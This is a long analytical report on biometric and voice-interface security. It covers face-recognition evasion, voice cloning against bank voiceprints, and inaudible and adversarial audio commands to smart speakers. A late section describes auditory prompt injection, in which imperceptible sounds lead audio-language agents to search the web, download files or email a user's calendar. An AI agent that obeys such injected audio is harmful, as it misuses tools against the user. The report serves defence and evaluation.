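Many people who avoid these cameras are not wanted for anything. London's police reported more than three million scans and 962 arrests in their annual report, or over 3,000 faces scanned for each arrest. The government's consultation on biometric technology drew 13,845 submissions, and Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* notes a recurring view among them that the technology should be used only in exceptional cases. A protester may reasonably fear that today's watchlist will grow, as the immigration list did within a year.

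Police reply that the cameras find people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences. A pattern that hides a peaceful protester also hides these people just as well, and their victims have a strong interest in seeing them arrested.

British guidance already accepts the simplest kind of avoidance. The College of Policing's *Where* says signs should give people time to exercise their right not to enter the area the cameras cover. Immigration Enforcement tells its officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate with image capture.

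Treating avoidance as suspicious would also be inefficient. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 passers-by cover part of their face because of weather, health, religion or privacy, and three of the five listed people are among them. Officers who stopped all 2,000 would make about 667 stops for each listed person they found. Both sides make valid points about the cameras themselves, but an operator has little reason to respond to evasion by stopping people who cover their faces.

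### Making evasion harder and measuring it

Better camera positions and lighting can help recognise evaders without singling anyone out. Immigration Enforcement recommends mounting cameras lower than ordinary CCTV, lighting faces evenly and using an "attractor" to draw people's eyes towards the lens. A second camera at another angle can capture the face of someone who looked down at the first. If each camera independently recognises 40% of evaders, together they recognise 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The real gain is smaller because a scarf hides the face from both cameras. In the example, the second camera can also add as many as 10 false alerts a day.

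Quality checks can show how many people the system never compared with the watchlist. If a separate sensor counts 100,000 people and the software extracts usable faces from 92,000, then 8,000 passed without a search. The Holyhead record gives only "faces seen", which leaves out anyone whose face the software did not find. The software may still extract a usable face from someone wearing face paint, so this check mainly measures the effect of covered faces and poor camera positions.

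The direct way to measure misses is to put volunteers on a test watchlist and send them past the camera. Immigration Enforcement does this at the start of a deployment with what it calls a Blue Watchlist. A test with few volunteers gives only a rough estimate. If the system recognises 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

An operator could send 20 volunteers past the cameras in ordinary clothes and another 20 in caps, scarves and sunglasses, with their heads down. If the system recognised 16 of the first group and 8 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The reference photographs should be as old and as poor as those on the real watchlist, because fresh portraits would make the system seem more accurate than it is in use.

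Human review reduces the harm from false alerts but cannot catch a listed person who triggers no alert. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they were as accurate as the passport officers in Sydney, who rejected 6% of valid photographs and accepted 14% of false ones, the 4 true and 10 false alerts in the example would lead officers to approach about 3.8 listed people and 1.4 others. The reviewers' task is probably harder than the passport officers', since a false alert usually involves a lookalike.

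A wanted person disguised in a cap and glasses may score just above the threshold but look unlike the watchlist photograph, so the reviewer dismisses the alert and records it as false. The operator should therefore have a second person examine a sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the first decision. The February policy does not make clear whether the images would still exist for this check, because it requires deletion of all personal data from alerts within 24 hours but also provides for the supplying police force to keep the paired images for accuracy reviews.

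## Deciding whether a voice can authenticate a caller

A bank that recognises callers by voice controls neither the microphone nor the room, whereas the operator of a watchlist camera can move the camera or improve the light. Speaker verification otherwise works much like face verification. The stored embedding of a customer's voice is often called a voiceprint.

### What the telephone takes away

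A traditional telephone line carries 8,000 sound samples a second, which can represent only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. Much of the sound of an "s" or an "f" lies above that limit, and so do some of the traces left by software that generates speech. Mobile and internet calls also compress the sound with a program called a codec. At its lowest setting, one common mobile codec sends 4,750 bits a second instead of 128,000. Traffic noise and cheap headsets make it even harder to compare voices.

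On an ordinary call, the bank also has no sensor it can trust. Its app can request a signed statement about the phone, but a call delivers only sound and a phone number, which a fraudster may have falsified. An attacker can hold a loudspeaker to the handset or feed an audio file straight into the call, so there is almost no difference between a presentation attack and an injection attack.

Many people's voices are easy to find in online videos, podcasts and voicemail greetings. ABA Banking Journal (2024) cites MIT and Google studies in which one minute of speech was enough to make a convincing copy. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* repeats the security company McAfee's claim that three seconds can produce an "85% voice match", but that figure is not the chance of passing a bank's voice check.

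### Recordings, copies and adversarial changes

A talented mimic is not the main worry. Security Management's *The Art and Science of Bypassing Biometric Screening*, which summarises a Europol report, explains that human imitation is unlikely to fool systems that measure the physical features of a voice. Recordings and software are more dangerous:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can say | Main obstacle |
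|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the customer saying the right words | Only what is on the recording | A phrase the attacker cannot predict |
| Voice conversion | A sample of the customer's voice, software and someone to speak | Anything, live | Traces left by the software |
| Cloned speech | A sample of the customer's voice and software that reads out text | Anything the attacker can type or generate | Traces left by the software |
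| Adversarial changes | Usually a converted or cloned voice, plus the model, its answers or a similar model | The same as the voice it alters | The changes may not survive the call |

Voice conversion keeps the speaker's words and timing but changes the voice to the customer's. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) notes that attackers can mount the first three attacks with readily available software and consumer devices. Experts quoted by ITPro say a cloned voice can now answer questions during a live call.

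Adversarial changes can raise the speaker score or hide the signs of synthesis. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the latest round of a research competition in detecting fake speech, included one filter for each purpose. Malafide works a little like the tone controls on a stereo, with settings chosen to make a detector classify synthetic speech as real. Malacopula, a more complex filter, makes the speech match the victim's voice more closely. Unlike a command hidden from human ears, the altered speech can sound odd, because nobody is listening on an automated line.

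Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that small adversarial changes to audio work well when the attacker has full access to the model, but often fail once a loudspeaker plays them into a room. This is less reassuring for a telephone line than for a door lock, because an attacker can avoid the loudspeaker by feeding the sound directly into the call, although the codec will still alter it.

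### The equal error rate

A cloned voice has to pass the verifier, which compares it with the customer's voice, and also a detector if the bank has one. Researchers usually rate both by the equal error rate (EER). Suppose a detector scores each call from 0 to 100 for how genuine it sounds, and a laboratory tries it on 100 genuine calls and 100 cloned ones:

| The detector accepts scores of | Genuine calls rejected | Cloned calls accepted |
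|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 1% | 20% |
| 55 or more | 5% | 5% |
| 70 or more | 18% | 1% |

At a threshold of 55, both error rates are 5%, so the EER is 5%. Guessing would give 50%. The EER of a verifier is calculated the same way, using calls from other people instead of cloned calls.

The EER lets researchers compare systems by a single number, but a bank would rarely choose the threshold at which it is measured. The verifier built by Wang and colleagues had an EER of 5% against strangers who used their own voices. At that threshold it would accept one stranger in 20, which is 500 times NIST's limit for the false match rate. A stricter threshold would reject more than 5% of genuine callers. The verifier was a standard research model tested on recordings of mixed quality, so a commercial product may do better. A buyer should ask for the false non-match rate at the false match rate it intends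 to use.

### What ASVspoof 5 tested

Earlier rounds of the ASVspoof competition used about 100 speakers recorded in a room without echoes. ASVspoof 5 took its speech from a collection of audiobooks that more than 4,000 people had recorded on many kinds of equipment. One group of contributors made synthetic speech, which the organisers used to train a stand-in verifier and several stand-in detectors. A second group cloned other speakers' voices, tested the clones on these stand-ins and adjusted their software until the clones fooled them more often.

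The main detection test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, many of them compressed by codecs. The fakes came from 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data: six kinds of cloned speech, three of voice conversion and seven that added an adversarial filter. The attack that was least effective at fooling the organisers' verifier became a greater threat when one of these filters, Malacopula, was added.

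None of the 16 attacks was a replay. The competition's earlier plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), had a separate task for recordings played back in a room, but ASVspoof 5 dropped it. A vendor's good result on ASVspoof 5 is therefore not evidence that its product can detect a replayed recording.

Researchers and vendors have continued to use the same data. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a recent research system, and *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) is a vendor's paper about its own detector, which also lists scores for four competitors from a public leaderboard:

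| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 5 data |
|---|---|
| The organisers' two baselines, 2024 | 29% and 36% |
| Best entry trained only on the competition's data, 2024 | 8.61% |
| Best entry that could use outside data and models, 2024 | 2.59% |
| Unified Shared Encoder, 2026 | 3.60% |
| Four commercial detectors on the leaderboard, 2026 | 0.38% to 0.79% |
| Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M, by its own account, 2026 | 0.14% |

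The baselines used designs that had done well in earlier rounds, so their failure in 2024 shows how quickly such results can go out of date. The commercial figures also call for some caution, because the leaderboard does not document which part of the data it uses. Developers now know all 16 attacks, so a low score no longer shows how well a detector handles an unfamiliar one.

The winning 2024 entry also had a problem that its EER does not reflect. Researchers calculate an EER by finding the best threshold after they know which recordings are fake, which a bank cannot do. The organisers therefore also judged each entry at a threshold fixed in advance, about −0.64 on a standard scale. The winner's scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold, so it would have accepted every fake. Entrants did not have to use the standard scale, and a bank could correct the fault by adjusting the scores,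 but it would need examples of the fakes it expects.

Another track tested verifiers and detectors together. The lowest error rate the organisers could calculate was 4.32%. At those settings, the system rejected 4.32% of genuine speakers and accepted 4.32% of other people using their own voices and 4.32% of fakes.

Even a detector with a low equal error rate (EER) raises many false alarms when fakes are rare, as with morphed photos at a border. If 100 of a bank's 1,000,000 calls use cloned voices, a detector with an EER of 2.59% catches about 97 of them. It also flags about 25,900 honest customers, so only about one in 267 flagged calls uses a cloned voice.

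### Unfamiliar generators and compressed calls

Like morph detectors, speech detectors do worse on fakes made with tools missing from their training data. Many of the traces they use come from the vocoder, the component that turns a description of the sound into an audible wave, so a different vocoder leaves different traces, however good or bad the voice sounds. In *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), for example, a detector with an EER of 2.85% on an earlier ASVspoof test was considerably worse at distinguishing the paper's impersonations from real speech than at distinguishing ordinary clones made with the program YourTTS. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen generators the hardest problem in the field and notes that the problem extends to methods that do not produce high-quality speech.

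Detectors can lose much of their accuracy on newer fakes. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on newer generators without retraining them and found a substantial gap in performance. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 freely downloadable detectors classified only 48% to 63% of clips correctly on a benchmark by the company Podonos, where guessing would get about 50%. One of the 11 labelled every clip as fake. Neural Defend has an interest in that comparison because it sells a competing product, but it plausibly attributes the low scores to old training data. Most free detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes were made with software from 2018 or earlier.

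Detectors can also miss cloned speech from a familiar program. The Unified Shared Encoder had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.48% on XTTS and 7.74% on YourTTS, both off-the-shelf cloning programs. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) also found that many models had error rates above 10% on YourTTS, even though the competition's development data included another version of it.

In those results, compression affected error rates less than the choice of generator did. The Unified Shared Encoder's error rates ranged from 2.88% to 3.49% for ten of the codec conditions and rose to 4.48% for the most compressed one. But the extra errors can fall mainly on honest callers with poor lines. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a model that recognised almost every fake in ASVspoof 5 but did badly overall because it mistook compressed genuine speech for synthetic speech. Training with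 added noise, simulated room echoes and reduced sound quality brought its error rate below 5.56%, the best result for a single model in the competition.

That remedy may not work for the newest codecs. A neural codec sends a short code that a network at the other end uses to rebuild the voice, and some speech generators use the same kind of network. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested detectors on speech made this way. Two of them had error rates of about 20% even after training on similar examples, and all of them did worse when the genuine speech had also passed through a neural codec. If telephone companies adopt such codecs, a genuine call could carry the same traces that detectors have learned to associate with fakes.

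A bank also can't rely on its agents to hear the difference between a real voice and a fake one. In the listening study *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people detected 75% to 77% of the fakes from two less convincing kinds of generator, but only 61% to 66% of those from commercial products and generators based on language models.

A buyer should therefore ask for results by generator and by type of line. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) is a good example because it separates older telephone codecs from those with better sound. But it uses the 2021 competition's data, which leaves out some of the main recent types of generator, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). A bank can fill that gap by having a laboratory clone consenting volunteers' voices with several current programs and use the clones in calls to the bank's own number.

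### Attacks on working systems

*Breaking security-critical voice authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) covers attacks on voice checks protected by spoofing detectors. Its preprint, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), describes black-box attacks that used altered speech to fool both the machines and human listeners. The researchers tested them in settings that represented a phone app and a telephone conversation. Both the attacks and the detectors of that time are now out of date. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) presents a newer black-box attack on the same combination of verifier and detector.

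Two journalists showed in early 2023 that an attacker may not need anything so elaborate. According to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI generated voice recording* (2023), a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a voice made by a free service. The AI Incident Database records that a Guardian journalist then used a cloned voice and a customer reference number to get into their own account at Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. Both journalists cloned their own voices and had plenty of clean recordings to work from. Two successes cannot establish how often such an attack would work, but they show that ordinary cloning software could pass a live check.

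The best-known thefts with cloned voices have deceived people rather than voiceprint systems. ITPro reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram lost a reported $108 million after a message purporting to come from its group's chief executive and a call imitating a lawyer's voice. Successful attacks on voiceprint systems are as hard to find in the records as those on face recognition. But according to Europol's report, organisations seldom record attacks on biometric systems as such, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety.

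### Checks that do not depend on the voice

The easiest improvement is to ask the caller to say a random phrase. Like random head turns in a face check, this mainly stops old recordings, since live voice cloning or conversion can produce any phrase. If the system asks only for digits, an attacker could also join recordings of all ten. A fixed phrase is worse because an attacker can reuse one good recording or clone.

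A bank can use evidence from the phone network to check whether a call really comes from the customer's number, and whether someone has recently moved that number to a new SIM card or another network. NIST recommends considering such changes before sending a code by telephone. The customer may just have a new phone, so a recent change is a reason to check further but doesn't prove fraud.

A registered device gives much stronger evidence. The bank sends a request to its app on the customer's phone, and the phone responds using a secret key that cloning the customer's voice does not reveal. The app should state what the customer is approving, because a fraudster may be on another line pretending to be the bank. A code the customer reads out is weaker, since the fraudster can ask for it and pass it on. NIST rejects requests that need only a tap to approve, because some people approve them just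 to stop the interruptions.

With a call-back, the agent hangs up and rings the number already on file. This defeats a caller who has only the customer's voice and personal details. It fails if the fraudster has taken over the number or persuaded the bank to change it, so the bank should not call back on a recently changed number.

McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are also adding fraud detection that runs throughout a call. This could catch an attacker who uses a cloned voice for the opening phrase and then speaks normally, but longer monitoring also raises the chance of flagging an honest caller.

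### NIST's ban and the replies to it

NIST's guideline on logging in, SP 800-63B-4, states that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device, so the ban applies even when the caller also has a registered phone. Face recognition is still allowed if it has presentation attack detection. The guideline is meant for US federal agencies, so private banks and foreign governments can decide for themselves.

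Good detectors stop most of the fakes in ASVspoof 5, and some customers have little of their speech online, so the evidence does not support the claim that AI has "fully defeated" voiceprints. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made that claim in July 2025 and called it crazy that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints, according to *From Voice to Device Biometrics*, Senapati's blog post for a company with a stake in the subject. Still, average performance is a poor defence, because a fraudster can choose both the victim and the voice generator.

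Banks and vendors mostly recommend using voice as one signal among several. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, an industry expert recommends adding layers of authentication instead of abandoning biometrics. Entersekt's *Why banks can no longer trust voice biometric authentication alone* warns that a system becomes predictable if voice is the final check. Security questions, the older alternative, are not safe either. KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* quotes an identity theft specialist who says the personal data behind them has already been compromised.

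That last point is a good argument against security questions, though it does not make voice secure. The defence based on several signals depends on how the bank combines them. Suppose a cloned voice passes in 10% of attempts and the attacker controls the customer's registered phone in 1% of cases, independently. If the bank requires both,

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

of attacks succeed. If it accepts either one,

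1 − 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 10.9%

succeed, which is worse than using voice alone. A bank that adds voice so that customers can skip the app has not added a layer.

NIST's position is safer for any service where a single false acceptance gives access to money or records. Such a service can still reasonably use voice to flag suspicious callers, which arguably avoids NIST's objection. A poor match, or a match with a known fraudster's voice, can prompt an agent to ask for more evidence. A good match gives the caller no access, so an attacker whose cloned voice passes gains very little.

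### What organisations do now

Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, still invites callers to enrol. iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million* shows how widely people had adopted the system by March 2020. A customer enters a reference number and repeats "In Australia, my voice identifies me", which replaces a PIN and security questions and gives access to the automated self-service line. The agency says the system can tell when someone is using a recording or pretending to be the customer, but its guidance gives no error rates and does not mention cloned voices. The Guardian journalist defeated essentially the same combination of a number and a voice. Whatever detection the agency has added since, it would be sensible to add a random phrase and a check in its app.

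Australia's tax office also continues to use voiceprints, according to the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026). Enrolment is optional, and callers without a voiceprint answer questions instead. The office sometimes creates voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records, which is closer to using voice as a warning signal.

The position at HMRC, the UK tax authority, is less clear. BBC's *HMRC to use voice recognition to speed up calls* reported plans to introduce it across HMRC's phone lines after long delays for callers, and ACCA's *Digital first services from HMRC* gave July 2025 as the date when all individual callers would be offered it. But Big Brother Watch's *The Telegraph* (2026), a note on a newspaper report of June 2026, lists "reintroducing" voice recognition among HMRC's plans, which suggests that HMRC had stopped using it. HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy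 Notice* told customers that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen". Even if that is true of the stored data, an attacker can copy the customer's voice instead.

Amazon has withdrawn its voice authentication service, while Microsoft is introducing one. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Connect Voice ID in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. A consultant quoted in the article blamed insufficient investment, so the withdrawal is not good evidence that Amazon thought cloning had made voice checks useless. Three months after support was due to end, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced a preview of voice authentication for calls handled by human or AI agents. One-time passcodes are optional in Microsoft's product, but a bank that buys it should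 require them, or preferably confirmation in the bank's own app, before any caller can move money or change a telephone number.

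## Securing voice-controlled devices against hidden commands

A smart speaker will usually carry out a command from anyone within range of its microphone, and the command may not sound like one to the people in the room. This is possible because microphones pick up some signals that people cannot hear, and because speech models detect words in sounds that people take for noise, music or somebody else's conversation. Fixing one of these weaknesses does little or nothing about the other, so makers have to deal with both.

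### How ultrasound becomes speech

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound reaching it. In a real one, the microphone and its amplifier add a little of the sound's square:

output = A × s + B × s²

An attacker takes a recorded command, m, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady tone whose frequency f is too high for people to hear:

s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

All the energy of this signal lies near f, so the room seems silent. But cos² equals one half plus a term at twice the frequency, so the squared part of the output is

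B × s² = B/2 + B × m + (B/2) × m² + terms near 2f

The term B × m is the spoken command, back at its ordinary frequencies. Devices have a filter that removes ultrasound, but it comes after the microphone and amplifier. By then the command is in the audible band, so the filter lets it through.

This squaring also limits the attack's range. Doubling the distance halves the sound pressure of an ordinary voice at the microphone, but it cuts the strength of the hidden command in the microphone's output to a quarter.

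*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested this attack on 16 models of phone, computer, smart speaker and car, and counted a success only if the device recognised every word correctly. Fifteen accepted a command. The exception, the iPhone 6 Plus, responded only to its wake word (the phrase, such as "Hey Siri", that activates an assistant), and only from 2 cm away. Commands worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s but only up to 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. Both ran Siri, so the microphone hardware seems to have mattered more than the software. Only three devices accepted commands from more than a metre away.

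Others soon extended the range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Turning up the ultrasound helps only up to a point, because the attacker's loudspeaker has a squared term too and starts to produce audible speech. Spreading the signal over many small loudspeakers reduces this leakage, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives the range of such an array as 7.6 metres.

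### How light moves a microphone

A microphone can respond to light as it does to sound if the light's brightness rises and falls with the sound wave of a command. For *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues opened a microphone to find out why. Light falling on the chip behind the diaphragm produced a current that the circuit processed as sound. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed that signal, but light on the diaphragm still produced one, probably by making it vibrate.

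All 17 devices tested accepted commands sent by light. Light no more powerful than a legal laser pointer could control two smart speakers from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Light from a tower 75 metres away also controlled a Google Home on a windowsill, through closed double glazing. Phones and tablets needed more light and could be controlled only from 5 to 20 metres.

An attacker using light needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, and a resident may notice the spot on the device. Infrared light leaves no visible spot, but the researchers tested it only at about 30 centimetres, for safety reasons.

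### Attacks through the owner's own loudspeakers

Ultrasound and laser attacks require someone with special equipment near the house. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack that needs neither, because the victim's own television or computer plays the commands from the soundtrack of an app, video or web page. The commands use frequencies just below ultrasound, which ordinary loudspeakers can play but most adults cannot hear.

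In one demonstration, a web page on a desktop computer played an inaudible command that made a nearby Android phone open a smart lock. An attacker can also make a phone play a command to itself, but has less than a second to do so because the phone mutes its loudspeaker after the wake word. Xia and colleagues found that 10 of 17 devices were vulnerable to commands from their own loudspeaker, and 16 to commands from another device. The iPhone 6 Plus again resisted attack.

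| Study | Signal | Devices that accepted commands | Greatest range | Standard of success at that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2017 | Ultrasound | 15 of 16 | 1.75 m | Every word correct |
| Sugawara and colleagues, 2020 | Light | 17 of 17 | At least 110 m | Four commands correct, three times in a row |
| Xia and colleagues, 2023 | Near-ultrasound | 16 of 17 | 4.6 m | At least 80% of attempts |

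The longest ranges overstate how well all three attacks work. A television could control an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres but an iPhone XR from only 35 cm. With the two devices 25 cm apart, the full command worked every time at bedroom noise levels but in only 40% of attempts at café noise levels.

### Have makers closed the hardware gap?

There is little evidence on whether products now on sale are still vulnerable. Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple and other companies about the light attack before making it public in November 2019. The 2023 tests suggest that the weakness to high-frequency sound, at least, had lasted, because a MacBook Pro released in 2021, four years after *DolphinAttack*, accepted hidden commands. However, most of the other devices tested were older, so the tests are a poor guide to current products.

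The one hardware change that Xia and colleagues traced made phones easier to attack. The iPhone 6 Plus resists attack because its amplifier has low gain, which keeps the squared term small at normal volumes. Later iPhones have high-gain amplifiers, perhaps because Siri worked poorly with the low-gain one.

Makers can also use software updates to change which commands need a PIN, so the 2019 findings about locks may no longer apply even to the same products. A buyer should repeat the tests on the current model and software instead of relying on the old results or a maker's assurance.

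### Finding words in noise and music

The second gap needs no fault in the microphone. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started with an arbitrary recording x and searched for a quiet change δ that would make the recogniser f produce a phrase t of their choice. In outline, the search is to

minimise loss(f(x + δ), t) + c × (size of δ)

The loss is small when the transcript is close to t, and c sets how much keeping the change quiet matters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adds that the researchers also limited how loud the change could be at any moment. This is the same kind of search as the one for patterned spectacles, but it adjusts thousands of sound samples for each second of audio instead of pixels.

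Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on DeepSpeech, a leading recogniser at the time. They could embed a sentence in music, or make the recogniser transcribe nothing when someone spoke. However, according to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), most of the altered recordings stopped working when random noise too faint to hear was added.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made the changes harder to hear by placing them where louder sounds mask them (*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*). The attack still succeeded for every full-sentence target. They also made versions that worked in simulated rooms, though this is weaker evidence than a test in a real room.

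### Why a real room is harder

A file reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. Sound played in a room reaches the microphone as

received sound = echoes of (x + δ) + noise

and the loudspeaker and microphone distort it further. At 1,000 Hz, a sound wave is about 34 cm long, so an echo that travels 17 cm farther than the direct sound arrives half a wave late and partly cancels it. Moving the device by the width of a hand changes which frequencies cancel. Ordinary speech survives because recognisers learn from recordings made in many rooms, but a finely tuned δ may not. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) names noise, echoes and loss of strength with distance as the main problems for similar attacks on speaker verification.

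As with the spectacles, an attacker can compensate by searching for one change that works under many simulated distortions of the sound. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports a test of this on Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes sound as well as text. The researchers played adversarial noise from a laptop and gave the recording to the model. Noise prepared without distortions never worked. When they randomly blanked out parts of the sound during the search, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, and adding random noise as well raised the rate further. They ran the model with only ten random seeds, so the 70% is a rough figure.

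*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that a plain speech recogniser got 7.45% of the words wrong in ordinary speech and 78.23% in altered speech when phones recorded both from a loudspeaker. This is strong evidence that someone can still disrupt transcription through the air, at least indoors, at a fixed volume and with the phone facing the loudspeaker. But making a recogniser hear a specific command, such as "unlock the front door", is much harder than making it mishear, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would work.

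### When a sound carries an instruction

With a plain recogniser, the attacker's words have to match a command the device supports. Newer assistants use a large audio-language model, which takes in sound and text together and determines what the assistant does. Some can also call tools, which are functions that search the web, download a file or send an email. An attacker can give the assistant a different task by altering a recording that the user asks it to process, such as a meeting to be summarised, in an attack called auditory prompt injection.

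Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested it on 13 such models. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The researchers therefore optimised each sound over 100 different requests and tested it on 100 others, and disguised the changes as slight reverberation. Average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. The table shows how often three of the models carried out an unauthorised action, with a range where the researchers tried two formats:

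| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The lowest figure has a simple explanation. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, and the attack stopped there.

Chen and colleagues had full access to the 13 models while preparing the sounds, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also tested commercial agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI, using only sounds that had already worked on these models and sending them as files rather than playing them aloud in a room. Two agents closely related to the local models misused tools in 58% and 65% of trials. A company that publishes one version of a model and sells another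 therefore lets attackers use the published version to prepare attacks on the commercial one.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested agents with a physical loudspeaker, including at distances of 2 to 5 metres. Success fell gradually as the loudspeaker moved to the side, but some attacks still worked on some models about half the time at a right angle. One attack uses a foreign language, which a model may understand when nobody in the room does, and in that case the attacker has less need for an imperceptible change.

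### Laboratory results and real burglaries

The researchers opened their own locks and attacked their own phones and accounts. Their papers show that these attacks are possible but report no burglary or theft by hidden command. A burglar would probably find most of these methods too much trouble. Hiding a command is only useful when someone is there to hear it, so if nobody is at home, a loud voice outside an open window may work as well as ultrasound.

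As with face and voice matching, real attacks could go unnoticed, because an assistant's log might not show whether a command came from a resident, a laser or a video. The lack of known attacks is some reason to tolerate cheap defences for now on a device that only plays music, but a weak reason to let a device unlock a house.

### What the defences cost the user

An opaque barrier inside the microphone port can block light while letting sound travel around it. The barrier needs to block infrared as well, and it should cost the user almost nothing. Thin fabric is not enough. The cloth-covered Google Home Mini needed 32 times as much light as the Google Home, but it still recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres. It recognised 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. Until manufacturers fit proper barriers, users can move their speakers out of sight of windows at no cost.

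Reducing the amplifier's gain would weaken ultrasonic commands, but it would also make the device much worse at recognizing soft speech. When Xia and colleagues played a soft voice from 20 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus recognized its wake word in 90% of attempts but none of the commands. Two later iPhones recognized every command even at 50 cm.

Software can do better by comparing the low frequencies in a recording with the square of the high ones. If the two match, the microphone probably created the command from a hidden signal. Xia and colleagues' check made no errors on 200 attacks and 100 genuine wake words. With only 100 genuine samples, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 3%, or roughly one rejected command every other day in a household that gives 20 a day. The check also needs a recording of the hidden signal, so it may miss ultrasound above the device's recording range.

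A device with several microphones can detect a light attack by comparing their signals, because sound from across the room reaches all of them while a narrow beam of light reaches only one. If the comparison works reliably, it requires no extra effort from the user. It makes a light attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since a wider beam can cover all the microphones.

None of these measures stops adversarial audio, because it reaches the microphone as ordinary audible sound. The next section covers training the model on altered sounds, which may help.

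Speaker matching offers some protection against both kinds of attack. Xia and colleagues suggest that it explains the short range on iPhones, because a distorted wake word no longer matches the owner's voice. But the phones that Sugawara and colleagues tested checked only the wake word and accepted the rest of the command in another voice. Among 18 ready-made synthetic voices, the researchers found one that passed for the owner on each of four phones and tablets, without the cloning described in the previous section. Matching can also shut out guests, children and an owner with a cold, so it suits a personal phone better than a shared speaker.

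Spoken confirmation takes a few seconds each time and would soon annoy people if every command required it, so it makes sense only for important actions. A random question is better than a plain "Are you sure?" because, as with a random phrase on a telephone line, an attacker cannot easily prepare the response in advance. Someone aiming a laser from another building also probably cannot hear the question.

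### Limiting what a voice can do

The most effective defence is to limit which actions a voice alone can trigger. Playing music, setting a timer and turning on a lamp do little harm if the command is false, and the user can easily undo them. Unlocking a door, spending money, switching off an alarm and sending private data should require more than a voice command. This limit works whether the false command arrives by ultrasound, light, music or a method not yet invented. It inconveniences users only when they give one of the few restricted commands.

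In 2019, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases by voices they didn't recognize but let the same voices unlock doors.

Assistants that call tools need a further rule, because actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. The attack in the table combined two useful actions, reading a calendar and sending email, to send the calendar to a stranger. One possible rule is to disable the assistant's tools while it processes somebody else's recording. The user would then have to tap to add an appointment mentioned in a voicemail.

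The program that runs the tools should enforce such limits. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model tended to ask for confirmation but nothing forced it to, and 59% of the attacks still succeeded. If the program refuses to send any email without the user's approval, that protection does not depend on the model, which the attacker may already control.

### Unlocking a front door

Suppose a living-room speaker is linked to the lock on the front door. A hidden command opens the door only if the speaker recognises it and the lock accepts it:

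chance of opening = (chance of recognition) × (chance that the lock accepts)

Assume that the speaker recognises 80% of hidden commands. The options then compare roughly as follows:

| Rule for unlocking | Chance that a hidden command opens the door | Cost to the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | 80% | None |
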